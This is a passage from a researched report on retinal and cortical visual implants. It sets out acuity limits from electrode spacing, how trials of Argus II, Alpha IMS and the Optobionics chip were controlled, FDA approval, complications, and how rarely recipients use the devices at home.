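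The axon model matched the drawings better for all four people, including drawings for electrodes the team had held back. Depending on the person, excitation spread 500 to 1,420 µm along the axons but only 144 to 437 µm across them. The longest spread is about two and a half times the electrode spacing of Argus II. Participants could also draw felt shapes fairly accurately after exploring them by hand, so poor drawing is unlikely to have produced the streaks.

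The study had only four participants, and the model did not fit them equally well. The axon map explained between 39% and 57% of the variation in phosphene angle for three participants, but only 2% for the fourth, who drew only thin lines. Beyeler and colleagues suspect that this person's electrodes were very close to the retina. In their simulations, moving an electrode away from the retina makes the phosphene rounder but also larger. If that is right, surgeons cannot solve the problem just by pressing the array closer, and the mixed results from Naidu's patients are less surprising.

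Even perfect electrodes would leave two further problems. Phosphenes fade quickly, but Argus II users who can recognise letters take more than 40 seconds to do so. The diseased retina also loses cells and forms new connections among the remaining cells, and an electrode above a depleted patch may have little to stimulate. The spacing calculation doesn't account for either problem, so it gives an upper bound for a still image, usually well above what an implant could achieve.

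### Why more electrodes in the cortex may not help

V1 gives extra space to the centre of gaze, an effect called cortical magnification. *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects* (Fine and Boynton, 2024) uses a map in which one degree of the visual field takes up about 10 mm of cortex at 1 degree from the centre of gaze and 0.7 mm at 20 degrees. Designers therefore seem to have plenty of room for a detailed picture if they pack electrodes into the cortex that represents the centre of gaze.

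Fine and Boynton think this is probably a mistake. Each neuron in V1 responds to a small region of the visual field, its receptive field, and the receptive fields of neighbouring neurons overlap. Their model, which they call a virtual patient, calculates which neurons an electrode excites and how strongly. It then adds up those neurons' receptive fields to predict the phosphene. A phosphene can't be much smaller than the receptive fields that make it up, however small the electrode. In the simulations, shrinking an electrode below a radius of 0.25 mm barely reduced the phosphene's size and gave it an odd, complicated shape.

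The same reasoning gives a useful spacing on the cortex. At a distance of x degrees from the centre of gaze, Fine and Boynton take the receptive field size to be 0.16 + 0.08x degrees. Multiplying by the magnification gives

useful spacing (mm) = (0.16 + 0.08x) × 15 / (x + 0.5)

This comes to 1.3 mm at 20 degrees and 2.4 mm at 1 degree (the paper gives 2.2). Electrodes closer together than this produce phosphenes that largely overlap. Electrodes should therefore be further apart in the part of the cortex that handles central vision, contrary to the usual plan. Fine and Boynton simulated three layouts with roughly similar numbers of electrodes, and the one with the fewest gave the clearest picture.

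They did not calculate an acuity, but their figures allow a rough estimate. At the exact centre of gaze, phosphenes are 0.16 degrees (9.6 arcminutes) apart, which would mean an acuity of about 20/190. That is optimistic, because spots so close together would blur into one another.

The best-known simulation shows how a film of a cat would look through 45,000 electrodes. The film is perfectly sharp at 45,000 pixels, but the simulated view is blurred and the cat is barely recognisable, according to the University of Washington's *UW model shows cortical implants like Elon Musk's Blindsight unlikely to exceed* (2024). Musk had written that Blindsight's resolution would be low at first but "ultimately may exceed normal human vision", as New Atlas reported in *Elon Musk's superhuman vision system looks terrible in simulations*. In this model, adding electrodes would not bring the implant to that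 level.

Normal sight is sharper than any single receptive field would allow. People can detect a break in a line that is smaller than the width of one photoreceptor, because even a point of light produces a pattern of activity across hundreds or thousands of neurons with different receptive fields, and the brain interprets the whole pattern. An electrode excites whichever cells are nearby, regardless of what each one normally contributes. This is the main reason phosphenes are not pixels. To reproduce the pattern, engineers would need to control individual cells and know the role of each. Fine points out that learning these roles by asking a blind person to draw what each of 44,000 cells produces would take years. Even at one cell a minute, it would take a two-hour session every day for a year.

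The model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.8 with patients' reports from earlier studies, for the brightness and size of phosphenes and for the current needed to see them. Most of the model's settings came from separate measurements of the visual cortex, but Fine and Boynton fitted some of the timing and brightness settings to patient data. They took the receptive field sizes from macaques and chose the smallest published values, which favours the implants. The model covers only V1 and leaves out interactions between electrodes and fading over several seconds. The researchers judged the quality of the simulated pictures by eye, and nobody tested whether people could do anything with them.

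The evidence from implants is also mixed. Informal reports from the Illinois device fit the model, with electrodes between 0.4 and 1.85 mm apart producing irregular phosphenes about half a degree across, some shaped like amoebas or crosses. But volunteers in the Spanish and NIH studies could distinguish phosphenes produced by electrodes half a millimetre apart or less. Telling two phosphenes apart is easier than using them to draw a fine line, which may account for some of the conflict. Still, these results are a reason to treat the model's spacing as an estimate. The Illinois team has modest expectations. Laws reports that they compare the view to looking through the holes of a colander, and the system will not let users see faces or watch television.

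### Can the brain learn to use a crude signal?

A common reply is that patients do not need a faithful copy of the normal signal if their brains can adapt and learn what the artificial one means. Some support comes from experiments reviewed in *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), in which monkeys learned to report electrical stimulation of visual areas beyond V1, apparently only after extensive training. But learning to notice a signal is a much smaller step than learning to extract fine detail from it.

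The drawings from the Argus I user are evidence against a large effect. He made them between four and six years after his operation and still saw lines and wedges, although ordinary experience with the implant had had time to turn streaks into dots. Fine says that neither her own research nor anyone else's has found "massive abilities to adapt to an incorrect code". But so few people have used these implants for long that this evidence is weaker than it may sound. Her university is still studying the question by showing simulated implant vision to sighted people, according to *Helping the brain adapt to new technologies for restoring sight*.

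Learning cannot restore detail that the electrodes never delivered, but it can help people scan a scene and interpret what they see. Changing the signal may help more. In an experiment that Fine and Boynton reproduced in their model, people could not recognise a letter when several cortical electrodes were active together, but could when the same electrodes traced its outline one after another. The model shows the same difference even though it includes no interactions between electrodes, which suggests that the problem with simultaneous stimulation lies partly in how people group the spots into a shape. Kozai (2026), in *We Learned to Read. We Never Learned to Write*, also considers tracing far more effective than lighting up all the dots at once. In August 2026, UCSB Computer Science's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* described another approach, in which deep learning adjusts the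 stimulation to the responses of a blind participant's cortex.

### What a ceiling can tell a forecaster

The calculated limit on an implant's vision is more useful for ruling out outcomes than for predicting what patients will achieve. Before the first operation, a forecaster could have used electrode spacing alone to say that Argus II would not let people read ordinary print without magnification. But of the three retinal implants in the table, only PRIMA matched its limit. Alpha IMS fell well short, and Argus II exceeded its limit, probably because patients moved their heads.

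Each ceiling also applies to only one design. Jensen and colleagues propose putting each electrode on a pillar 35 µm tall, so that it reaches through the debris to the bipolar cells. In their simulations, a chip with 20 µm pixels resolves gaps as small as 24 µm where the debris is 37 µm thick, compared with 120 µm for PRIMA. Where the debris is 57 µm thick, the smallest gap it resolves grows to 56 µm, and 30 µm pixels do slightly better on average. *Enhancing prosthetic vision by upgrade of a subretinal photovoltaic implant in situ* explores replacing an old chip with a newer one in the same place, so existing patients might benefit as well.

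Improving the best vision that retinal implants could give is largely an engineering problem with a plausible solution, while for cortical implants it may depend on reproducing a neural code that nobody yet knows how to find in a blind person. A forecaster should give improvement in retinal implants a much higher probability, but should not assume that today's implant has the acuity expected of its successor. PRIMA took nine years to go from its first human user to European approval. A pillar chip could reuse PRIMA's surgery and glasses, which might shorten that time, but it would still have to work in a human eye first.

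## Checking the controls and what the tests measured

A gain in vision can fall within the limit set by electrode spacing without being caused by the electrodes. Surgery may have changed the eye, or patients may have got better at the test with practice. Even when the electrodes did cause the gain, the test may have little relevance to what a blind person needs. An evaluator therefore has to check what the researchers compared the result with and what the patients had to do.

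### Gains where there was no chip

The artificial silicon retina, from the American company Optobionics, was a disc 2 mm wide and 25 µm thick that surgeons placed under the retina. It carried about 5,000 light-sensitive diodes, each with its own electrode, and was powered only by light entering the eye. In 2004 Alan Chow, the company's founder, and colleagues reported on six people with retinitis pigmentosa who had received the chip in one eye. All six improved, and some gains were in parts of the retina far from the chip. Chow later told a conference that all of the first ten patients had improved on objective tests and that nine had noticed a difference, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Favorable results persist with implant*.

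The location of the patients' gains was a reason to doubt that the chip provided artificial sight. An implant that replaces dead photoreceptors should produce vision where its electrodes are. The surgeons had put the chip 20 degrees from the macula, and a chip 2 mm wide covers only about 7 degrees of the visual field, yet the patients' central vision improved, including their acuity and colour vision. In *Neuroprotection of Photoreceptors in the RCS Rat After Implantation of a Subretinal Implant*, Pardue, Phillips and colleagues (2006), including Chow, wrote that direct stimulation could not easily explain this. They suspected that weak current prompts the retina to protect its surviving photoreceptors.

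Brandli, Luu and colleagues (2016) note in *Progress in the clinical development and utilization of vision prostheses* that ordinary light was too weak for unpowered photodiodes to activate ganglion cells in a degenerated retina.

Experiments on rats with an inherited retinal disease gave some evidence that implants protect the retina, but little evidence that electrical current was responsible. *Neuroprotective effect of subretinal implants in the RCS rat* (2005) compared working chips, inactive chips, sham surgery and no surgery. Four to six weeks after surgery, eyes with working chips gave electrical responses to light that were 30 to 70% larger than those of the other eyes, but this advantage had gone by eight weeks. Both kinds of chip had preserved more nearby photoreceptors than sham surgery or no surgery, so an inactive chip may have been enough to protect them.

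Surgery alone can also help these rats. In *Long-term Rescue of Photoreceptors in a Rodent Model of Retinitis Pigmentosa*, Lorach, Kang and colleagues (2018) washed out the debris that builds up under the retina in this strain, and the photoreceptors lasted about three times as long. They criticised earlier work on the same rats, including studies of retinal implants, for leaving out proper sham surgery. Their result makes surgery a serious alternative explanation for what happened to Chow's patients, but it does not settle the question, because the rats have one particular mutation and the washing was more thorough than an ordinary sham operation.

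The company's next trial had a better control. Researchers randomly chose one eye of each of 20 patients to receive the chip and used the other eye for comparison. Ophthalmology Times' *ASR subretinal implant for retinitis pigmentosa disappointing* (2007) reports that after two years, 16% of the implanted eyes had gained at least ten letters on the chart, compared with 5% of the untreated eyes. With 19 patients measured, those percentages correspond to three implanted eyes and one untreated eye.

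The investigators then looked for reasons the effect was so small. They had dilated the patients' pupils for the vision tests, and some patients had developed cataracts, both of which increase glare. After the one-year evaluation, they also wrote their own definition of a meaningful response, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Artificial silicon retina microchip improves vision in some RP patients*. Among the ten patients with at most one of the two problems, 40% of implanted eyes and none of the untreated eyes had improved at one year. By 18 to 24 months, 20% of the untreated eyes had improved.

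A subgroup chosen after the results are in can easily mislead, so the investigators were right to run a new trial. All 12 patients, in Mexico City, had artificial lenses and so could not have ordinary cataracts, and nobody dilated their pupils for the tests. This time one implanted eye (8%) gained ten letters or more, compared with two untreated eyes (16%). These numbers are too small to show that the chip did harm, but the new trial did not reproduce the subgroup's favourable result. John Pollack, who had co-written the 2004 report, called the improvements "underwhelming".

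### Argus II, on and off

Second Sight's trial of Argus II enrolled 30 people at ten centres in the United States and Europe between 2007 and 2009. Twenty-nine could barely perceive light, and one could not perceive it at all. Surgeons put an implant in each patient's worse eye. The patients took each test with the system on and again with it off, when they had only their remaining sight. The trial had no sham surgery and no untreated group, as da Cruz, Dorn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Five-Year Safety and Performance Results from the Argus II Retinal Prosthesis System*.

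This comparison addresses the main doubt about Optobionics. If surgery or weak current had improved the retina in general, patients would keep most of that improvement with the system off. The comparison does not control for expectation, because patients could see and hear that the system was on and may have tried harder. It also doesn't show how the implant compares with a cane, a guide dog or touch.

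The trial had three main tests of visual function, all on a computer screen:

- In square localisation, the patient tries to touch a white square on a black touch screen.
- In direction of motion, a bright bar crosses the screen and the patient indicates which way it went.
- In grating acuity, the patient sees stripes of various widths and has to say which way they run, from four choices.

For the first two tests, the table gives the share of patients who did significantly better with the system on. For gratings, it gives the share who scored above the bottom of the scale with the system on, since no patient did so with it off. The one-year figures come from Brandli and colleagues and from Geruschat and colleagues, whose study of everyday tasks is discussed below. The head counts are calculated from the percentages.

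| Test | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square localisation | 94% | 89% (25 of 28) | 81% (17 of 21) |
| Direction of motion | 62.5% | 56% (15 of 27) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| Grating acuity | 48% | 33% (9 of 27) | 38% (8 of 21) |

The investigators added the square and motion tests partway through the trial, so the one-year results for those are incomplete. The later columns cover only evaluable participants, meaning those the team could measure at the time. Da Cruz and colleagues mention the rise in grating acuity from 33% to 38% as a sign of stable benefit, but the number of people who passed fell from nine to eight. Of all 30 people who had the operation, 17 (57%) showed a benefit on squares at five years, 10 (33%) on motion and 8 (27%) on gratings. These are minimum figures, since some of the missing patients had only skipped a visit. Da Cruz and colleagues acknowledge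 that the dropouts may have biased the later results.

The tests also required little vision to pass. The lowest acuity on the grating scale is logMAR 2.9, at which each stripe is about 13 degrees wide. That is 794 times the width of the finest stripe a normal eye can resolve, and wider than the shorter side of the area the implant covers. Someone who passes at this level can tell a very broad light band from a dark one. In principle, a person with one working electrode could touch the white square by turning their head until a light appeared.

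Brandli and colleagues report that six patients could identify small letters, the smallest 0.9 cm tall at a distance of 30 cm, and four could read words of two to four letters that they had not rehearsed. If those smallest letters had the proportions of an eye chart, their strokes were about 21 arcminutes wide, which would mean an acuity of about 20/410. That is five times finer than the electrode spacing allows in a still picture and three times finer than the best grating result. Head movements probably explain part of the gap, and a limited choice of letters can also raise a score. In another test, two Argus II users named the letter correctly in 27 of 36 trials, but they had only O, V, K and Z to choose from, so guessing would have given about nine correct answers.

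Speed also matters, and a score for letters read correctly doesn't measure it. *Clinical Progress and Optimization of Information Processing in Artificial Visual Prostheses* cites a report of a patient who needed between 6 and 221 seconds to recognise a single letter. At 40 seconds a letter, a five-letter word takes more than three minutes.

### Ratings of everyday tasks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Second Sight that laboratory tests would not be enough and asked for an assessment in patients' real surroundings. This led to the Functional Low-Vision Observer Rated Assessment (FLORA), a list of 35 tasks created for people with retinal implants. *An analysis of observer-rated functional vision in patients implanted with the Argus II* (Geruschat, Richards and colleagues, 2016) reported the results for 26 patients. Two Second Sight employees who owned shares in the company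 co-wrote the paper.

The raters were specialists in rehabilitation for the blind, occupational therapy and similar fields. At the FDA's request, none worked for the company or had a financial stake in it, though the company trained them and paid for their time. They visited each patient at home, chose tasks to suit that patient's goals, and scored each task from 1 (easy) to 4 (impossible), first with the system on and then with it off.

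With the system on, 24 of the 35 tasks were significantly easier, two were significantly harder and nine showed no clear difference. The largest gains were in sorting light from dark laundry (1.89 points) and finding doorways (1.83). The five tasks that improved most all depend on noticing light or strong contrast. Telling which way another person was facing hardly improved, and cutting food did not improve at all.

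The two harder tasks were moving around the home and finding the top or bottom step of a staircase. Geruschat and colleagues suggest that blind people move around familiar places mainly from memory, so the result did not surprise them. But the staircase result is more serious than one task out of 35 might seem, because a mistake on a staircase can cause a fall.

An average rating can also improve a lot and still be poor. For tasks that involved other people, such as noticing someone approach, the average went from 3.92 (almost impossible) with the system off to 3.13 (difficult) with it on.

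The figure of 24 out of 35 can't be read as a share of everyday tasks, because the designers included only tasks in which sight from an implant might help, and left out reading ordinary print and driving. The raters also knew when the system was on. Patients always tried each task with the system on first, then off. Geruschat and colleagues argue that this order worked against the implant, because patients had already practised the task before trying it with the system off. That is reasonable, although tiredness could have had the opposite effect.

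Other results from the same trial are more mixed. *Effects of the Argus II Retinal Prosthesis System on the Quality of Life* (White, Knight and colleagues, 2021) summarises a study of three practical tasks. With the system on, 21 of 28 patients were better at sorting socks and 18 of 27 were better at following a pavement. Eighteen of 27 could tell which way a person was walking more often than chance, compared with six when the system was off. But patients' overall scores on a quality-of-life questionnaire did not change significantly over three years. Scores on three of its six parts did improve among patients whose blindness had been affecting those parts of their lives before the operation.

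The trial used another questionnaire, the Activity Inventory, as a secondary measure. Da Cruz and colleagues left out its results because it had not been fully validated for people with so little sight. This is a fair reason, but Geruschat and colleagues say that no validated test of functional vision existed for such patients, and the FLORA results were published even though FLORA was also new.

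### What the operation cost patients

By five years, 12 of the 30 patients had suffered 24 serious adverse events related to the surgery or the device. All but one of these events occurred in the first three years. The most common were erosion of the membrane covering the eye and abnormally low pressure inside it, each affecting four patients. Three patients had a presumed infection inside the eye. Doctors could treat all of these problems, and no patient lost an eye.

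Surgeons removed all or part of three implants, and two more stopped working after about four years. Four patients had further serious problems after five years, so the risk continued after the eye had healed. *Phthisis Bulbi in a Retinitis Pigmentosa Patient after Argus II Implantation* describes a patient outside the trial whose eye shrank and failed. A later series of ten patients had a better safety record, with no implants removed over an average of about two years (*Argus II retinal prosthesis for retinitis pigmentosa in the Middle East*). Surgeons had more experience by then, but ten patients are too few to show how much that helped.

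An independent doctor monitored safety during the trial and reviewed each adverse event. Second Sight helped design the trial, analyze the results and write the paper. This is normal for a device trial, but it is another reason to rely more on the paper's counts than on how it describes them.

### Alpha IMS and Alpha AMS

The German subretinal implants went through similar tests. Stingl, Bartz-Schmidt and colleagues published the early trial of Alpha IMS in 2013 as *Artificial vision with wirelessly powered subretinal electronic implant alpha-IMS*. According to Brandli and colleagues, eight of the nine patients saw light through the implant, seven could locate it, five could detect movement and three could read large letters. Two managed a Landolt ring test, which requires finding the gap in a ring, and the better score was logMAR 1.4.

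A larger trial followed 29 patients for a year. Four (14%) could read large letters, and the best acuity with Landolt rings was 20/546. Thirteen reported seeing shapes and details in daily life, eight could find objects without seeing detail, and eight noticed no improvement. Ophthalmology Times Europe's *Improving vision with electronic retinal implants* (2017) describes the result more favourably, saying that 21 of the 29 patients reported significant improvement. That number seems to combine the thirteen who saw detail with the eight who could only find objects. Robert MacLaren, one of the investigators, called some of the results "spectacular".

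The same trial recorded a grating acuity of up to 3.3 cycles per degree. One cycle is a dark stripe plus a light one, so each stripe was about 9 arcminutes wide, or 20/182. This is three times finer than the best result with rings, and finer than the 20/292 that the chip's assumed pixel spacing should allow. People can sometimes tell which way stripes run from flicker or uneven brightness, without seeing the stripes separately. The ring result is therefore the safer measure of acuity. Anyone comparing two implants has to check that the figures come from the same kind of test.

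The benefit also seems to have faded. One month after surgery, 27 patients could see light through the implant, but at twelve months only ten could. Brandli and colleagues suggest that retinal function had declined, though failing electronics would produce the same pattern. They add that without a randomised trial it would be hard to tell whether the disease or the device was responsible.

Stingl, Schippert and colleagues (2017) tested Alpha AMS, the successor to Alpha IMS, in 15 patients in *Interim Results of a Multicenter Trial with the New Electronic Subretinal Implant Alpha AMS*. The review *Clinical Progress* gives Alpha AMS a best acuity of 20/546, the same as Alpha IMS. It also describes three patients who recognised only T, V, L, I and O when shown single letters from the whole alphabet. Some of the two implants' results may be mixed up in the review, because it also gives Alpha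 AMS the approval date of Alpha IMS. But two implants tested with the same set of rings could well share a best score.

### A ladder of tests

These tests can be ranked from seeing any light to managing daily tasks by sight without help. The Argus II figures below are from three years after surgery wherever the trial reported results for that point.

| Rung | Argus II | Alpha IMS |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing light | 30 of 30 | 8 of 9 in the first trial; 27 of 29 in the second, then 10 after a year |
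| Locating light | 25 of 28 | 7 of 9; in the second trial 40%, then 20% after a year |
| Detecting movement | 15 of 27 | 5 of 9 |
| Resolving stripes | 9 of 27 | Up to 3.3 cycles per degree |
| Recognising letters | Six read small letters; four of the group read short words | 3 of 9; 4 of 29 |
| Staged practical tasks | Success rate of 54% at finding a door and 68% at following a line | Improved recognition of geometric shapes |
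| Daily tasks, rated by an observer or the patient | 24 of 35 tasks easier | 13 of 29 reported sight they used in daily life |
| Daily tasks by sight, unaided and out of habit | Not measured | Not measured |

Fewer patients generally succeed as the tests move from detecting light to recognizing letters. Success then rises again on the practical tasks, because everyday tasks can require very little vision. A person can sort black socks from white ones, or find a dark felt "door" on a pale wall, by noticing contrast. That is why three-quarters of the Argus II patients improved at sorting socks, although only a third could resolve the stripes.

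Success with socks therefore gives a forecaster little reason to expect success with faces or print. Each rung needs its own evidence.

Optobionics' patients are hard to rank. They read letters on a chart, which would rank them fairly high, but some had an acuity as good as 20/80 before the operation, so their scores measured the sight they already had plus whatever the surgery and the chip added. On a questionnaire about everyday vision, two of 19 patients reported an improvement and 17 reported no change.

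### An attempt at common tests

Each company built its own tests, so nobody could compare their implants properly. Second Sight designed its three screen tests for Argus II, while the Alpha trials used rings, gratings and patients' reports. In 2014 researchers set up an international taskforce called HOVER (Harmonization of Outcomes and Vision Endpoints in Vision Restoration Trials) to deal with this. More than 80 specialists took part, and the taskforce published its recommendations in 2020.

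The recommendations cover how to run and report tests for people with very little sight, from light detection and visual acuity to mobility, daily activities and patients' own reports. They also apply to other treatments, such as gene therapy, so that doctors could eventually compare implants with them. Following the recommendations is voluntary, but the taskforce encouraged groups that do so to say so publicly, which lets readers see who has agreed to the same rules. By 2020, though, the main trials of Argus II and the Alpha implants were over, and their results remain as hard to compare as before.

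### What American approval certified

The FDA approved Argus II under the humanitarian device exemption, which in 2013 covered conditions affecting fewer than 4,000 people a year in the United States. Ordinary approval of a high-risk device requires the company to prove that the device is effective, but the exemption does not. The company instead has to show that the device will not expose patients to an unreasonable risk, and that its probable health benefit outweighs the risk of injury, given the alternatives.

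"Probable benefit" fairly describes what the Argus II trial found. The trial tested thirty patients with the device on and off, and provided good evidence that it let most of them locate a light but much weaker evidence that it improved their lives. News reports and reviews often shorten the decision to "FDA-approved", and a reader who knows the phrase from medicines will assume that the agency had seen proof of effectiveness. For a forecaster, this approval is a sign that the device is reasonably safe and has some effect, but a weaker sign than full approval that people will keep using it.

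In 2015 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, asked for evidence that better scores on vision tests led to a better quality of life. White and colleagues designed a study of ten patients to test this. Independent researchers would interview the patients before the operation and a year after. The study never took place because Second Sight withdrew the implant from sale in the United Kingdom.

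### The developers' defence

The people who built these implants have a good answer to much of this criticism. Their patients had almost no sight and, in most cases, no other treatment. Being able to find a doorway or know that someone has come into the room may matter a great deal to them, even if it barely changes their measured acuity. Tests designed for people with moderately poor sight would have missed such gains, so it made sense to invent new tests.

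They also argue that a randomised trial is impractical for a rare disease. Sham surgery is a particular problem because it would expose blind people to the risks of an operation with no prospect of benefit. Ophthalmology Times made a related point about Argus II at three years, noting that the usual worry in eye surgery is loss of vision and that these patients had very little to lose. That is true of their sight, but by then 11 of the 30 had needed treatment for serious complications.

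The argument against sham surgery is convincing for Argus II, because switching the device off already controls for most effects of the operation. It is less convincing for an implant like Optobionics', which nobody could switch off. Randomly choosing one eye to receive that implant was a workable substitute for sham surgery, and it changed the assessment of the implant with only 20 patients.

A simpler control would have resolved some of the remaining doubts about Argus II. Researchers can scramble the device so that each part of the camera's picture goes to the wrong electrode. The patient still sees flashes and hears the same sounds, but the flashes have no usable layout, and the patient does not know which setting is on. Any advantage of the normal setting over the scrambled one must come from the arrangement of the flashes.

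Researchers had already used this method with Argus I and Argus II. Geruschat and colleagues decided against it for FLORA because staff would have had to load the scrambled settings in the clinic before each home visit. They also thought it had little relevance to patients, who care whether the device helps, not why. They are right about a patient deciding whether to switch the device on, but the reason matters to anyone trying to predict what a better implant could do. If patients find doorways by noticing a change in brightness, adding more electrodes may not help them much, and a much simpler device might do the same job without surgery.

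## Finding out whether people use the implant at home

The raters who visited Argus II patients at home picked the tasks and had the patients switch the system on, so their scores don't show whether patients switched it on without being asked. To find that out, researchers have to ask people how often they use their implant, what they use it for and what they do instead. Few have done so, mostly with small groups.

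### Twelve daily activities

Nadolskis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Prosthetic Development With Implantee Needs*, interviewed six people with implants, four with Argus II and two with Orion. All had lived with the device for at least five years. For each of twelve activities, from cooking to paid work, they said whether they used the implant daily, weekly, monthly, yearly or never. The team also asked six researchers in the field how often they expected implant users to do so. Adding up the 72 answers from each group gives these totals:

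| Answer | Implant users | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 4 | 17 |
| Weekly | 1 | 18 |
| Monthly | 3 | 5 |
| Yearly | 7 | 3 |
| Never | 57 | 29 |

None of the users was using the implant to read, prepare meals, manage money or medication, or operate a phone or computer. Two answered "never" for all twelve activities. All five "daily" and "weekly" answers came from one man with Argus II, who relied on it outdoors to follow streets and identify buildings. It also helped him notice people arriving and leaving at parties and in restaurants.

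Five of the six researchers expected people not to use the implants for reading, and one answered "never" for every activity, so Nadolskis and colleagues overstate slightly when they say that most of the researchers expected use for nearly all the activities. Expectations still far exceeded actual use for housework. Five researchers expected people to use the implant for laundry every week. This was reasonable, because sorting light from dark laundry had shown the largest gain in the home ratings of Argus II. Only one of the six users used it for laundry, about once a month. Another had tried sorting socks but found the glasses more trouble than help, and the cord got in the way.

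Six people are a very small sample, although they included two of the three who still had an Orion implant. The team found them partly through research contacts. It asked about current use, after Second Sight had stopped making and supporting Argus II, so earlier use may have been higher. The researchers were describing implant users in general, and some had newer, unreleased features in mind. Some answers are also inconsistent. The heaviest user reported using his implant daily for work, but the paper lists him as not employed. One of the two people who answered "never" throughout also described using his implant to orient himself inside shops, after his guide dog had led him to the entrance.

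### How often people switch it on

Other reports also suggest that regular use is uncommon, but they vary widely. *Full gaze contingency provides better reading performance than head steering alone* (Paraskevoudi and Pezaris, 2021) cites a finding that two-thirds of Argus II patients used the device for less than five hours a week. Of three users who described their habits for *Factors affecting two-point discrimination in Argus II patients* (2022), one used the device for about 20 hours a week, another for about two hours a day outdoors, and the third once a month.

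The third user also needed the strongest currents to see anything. When two electrodes were active, this person saw two separate shapes in only 37% of trials, compared with 64% and 69% for the other two. People with a clearer signal may find the device more worthwhile, or regular use may make the signal easier to interpret, but three people are too few to tell.

The lowest figure comes from *What do blind people “see” with retinal prostheses?* (Erickson-Davis and Korzybska, 2021), in which a researcher said that none of the 12 recipients he had worked with on one study were still using the device two years later. This is one person's recollection, but the higher figures may overstate use, because they come from people who were still volunteering for experiments, and people who have stopped using the device are less likely to volunteer.

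### Learning to interpret the flashes

The anthropologists Erickson-Davis and Korzybska observed and interviewed 16 people in Paris and London who had Argus II or the French implant IRIS II. One person saw red diamonds, another "exploding, pink popcorn", and a third saw cheese puffs whizzing sideways. Their descriptions had little in common with the tidy white dots that designers hope for. The picture became more chaotic once the camera was on and all the electrodes could work together.

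Training began with simple objects, such as a white ball on a black table. Patients moved their heads to find the ball, reached out to touch it, and learned which flashes went with it. They moved on to other shapes and then to a corridor, where they looked for the lines of the walls and doors. Outdoors they had to combine the flashes with other clues. A vertical line beside a pavement could be a pole, a post or a tree, and lots of little flashes when they tilted the camera upwards were probably leaves. One woman said she pieced a car together like a puzzle from the different brightness of its bumper, bonnet and windscreen.

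Erickson-Davis and Korzybska call this learned vocabulary a "lexicon of flashes". All the recipients, and the specialists who trained them, said that the flashes did not change, even over years. Recipients only got better at working out what the flashes meant. This fits the drawings made by the Argus I user who still saw streaks after several years.

In *Visual–tactile shape perception in Argus II Participants*, Saltzmann and Stiles (2025) tested 11 people who had had Argus II for between ten months and ten years. Each person felt a shape and then used the implant to judge whether a second shape matched it. Among the six people with up to 42 months of use, those with more experience did better (correlation of 0.89). The five with longer use showed no clear trend.

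This looks like early learning followed by a plateau, but the evidence is weak. Saltzmann and Stiles compared different people instead of following the same people over time, and they decided how to split the group only after looking at the data. They also asked participants how their ability with the device had changed. Of the ten who replied, four said it had stayed the same, three said it had steadily improved, two said it had steadily declined, and one said it had improved and then declined. All three who reported a decline were among those who had used the device longest.

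### Why people stop using it

Scanning with the head is slow. Argus II wearers keep their eyes pointing straight ahead and sweep their heads widely to find an object, then make small head movements to stop the image from fading. Paraskevoudi and Pezaris tested how head scanning affects reading speed with 23 sighted volunteers, who read short sentences through a simulated implant with 2,000 phosphenes. With the largest print, they typically read 60 words a minute when the picture followed their eyes and 0.7 when they had to steer it with their heads.

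The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, because the volunteers had almost no practice at steering with their heads. In an earlier experiment with trained Argus II patients, adding an eye tracker reduced the average pointing error from 5.1 to 3.7 degrees, a much smaller gain than in the simulation. But Paraskevoudi and Pezaris estimate that even good Argus II readers managed less than one word a minute.

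The effort does not go away with practice either. Everyone Erickson-Davis and Korzybska spoke to, including the patients the companies showed off, said that using the device remained mentally exhausting. A rehabilitation specialist thought this was probably why most people gave up soon after their training ended. One woman, who had most wanted her Argus II to help her cross streets, told Nadolskis and colleagues that she had switched it off while crossing one because there were too many flashing lights.

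Equipment also fails, and some IRIS II implants stopped working early. Among four Argus II users in London, the share of electrodes that still worked ranged from 47% to 100%. Saltzmann and Stiles note that electrodes can need more current over the years and that the array sometimes rotates around the tack holding it in place. Users may not know whether the fault lies with the device or with them. One man was told that his eye, not the implant, had stopped working, but nobody showed him any evidence. Several people blamed themselves when they got little from their implants, so technical faults may explain some of what looks like a loss of interest.

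Trial results can also overstate what buyers will do with an implant. Company researchers told Erickson-Davis and Korzybska that they looked for "fighters", ideally soldiers and former athletes, who would persist with the training. Trial volunteers then received extensive coaching and visited the laboratory regularly. Buyers were selected and trained less rigorously, and often had to seek help themselves. We cannot tell from the interviews by Nadolskis and colleagues how much this mattered. The two Orion users, who were in a trial, answered "never" 71% of the time, and the four Argus II buyers did so 83% of the time. But the heaviest user was a buyer, and all four buyers had also taken part in research.

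Finally, blind people already have other aids, which keep improving. Three of the six users said they could get around faster and more reliably with a cane than with the implant. Guide dogs avoid obstacles without the owner having to interpret anything. Screen readers turn text into speech, and one of the researchers saw no reason to read with an implant except for pleasure. Girvin had made much the same point in 1988.

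Phone apps can now use AI to read labels aloud and describe a scene. One Orion user listed such apps first among his aids, although he said that none of them could do what his implant did. An app needs no surgery and can improve quickly, while the electrodes in an eye or brain stay as they are. Anyone forecasting the use of an implant that is ten years from sale therefore has to compare it with the aids available by then.

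### Comparing the implant with the best alternative

Most trials compare an implant switched on with the same implant switched off. For a person deciding whether to wear it, a more useful comparison is

benefit = result with the implant and usual aids − result with usual aids alone

How useful the implant looks in the shape test depends heavily on what it is compared with. Saltzmann and Stiles used four white cardboard shapes: an upright rectangle, the same rectangle on its side, a large circle and a small one. Participants examined two shapes in turn and said whether they matched, so guessing would be right about half the time. Using only the implant, they were right 65% of the time. That is 15 percentage points better than guessing, which is all they could do with the implant off and without touching the shapes. But when the same people switched off the implant and felt the shapes through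 a cloth, they were right 98% of the time, so nobody who could reach the shapes would have a practical reason to put the glasses on.

Touch only works within arm's reach, so an implant is more likely to be useful at a distance. Garcia, Petrini and colleagues (2015), in *Visual and Non-Visual Navigation in Blind Patients with a Retinal Prosthesis*, tested this with the four London users in a dark room with one lit lamp. All four could walk straight to the lamp from ten different places, which on its own would suggest that the implant helps people get around.

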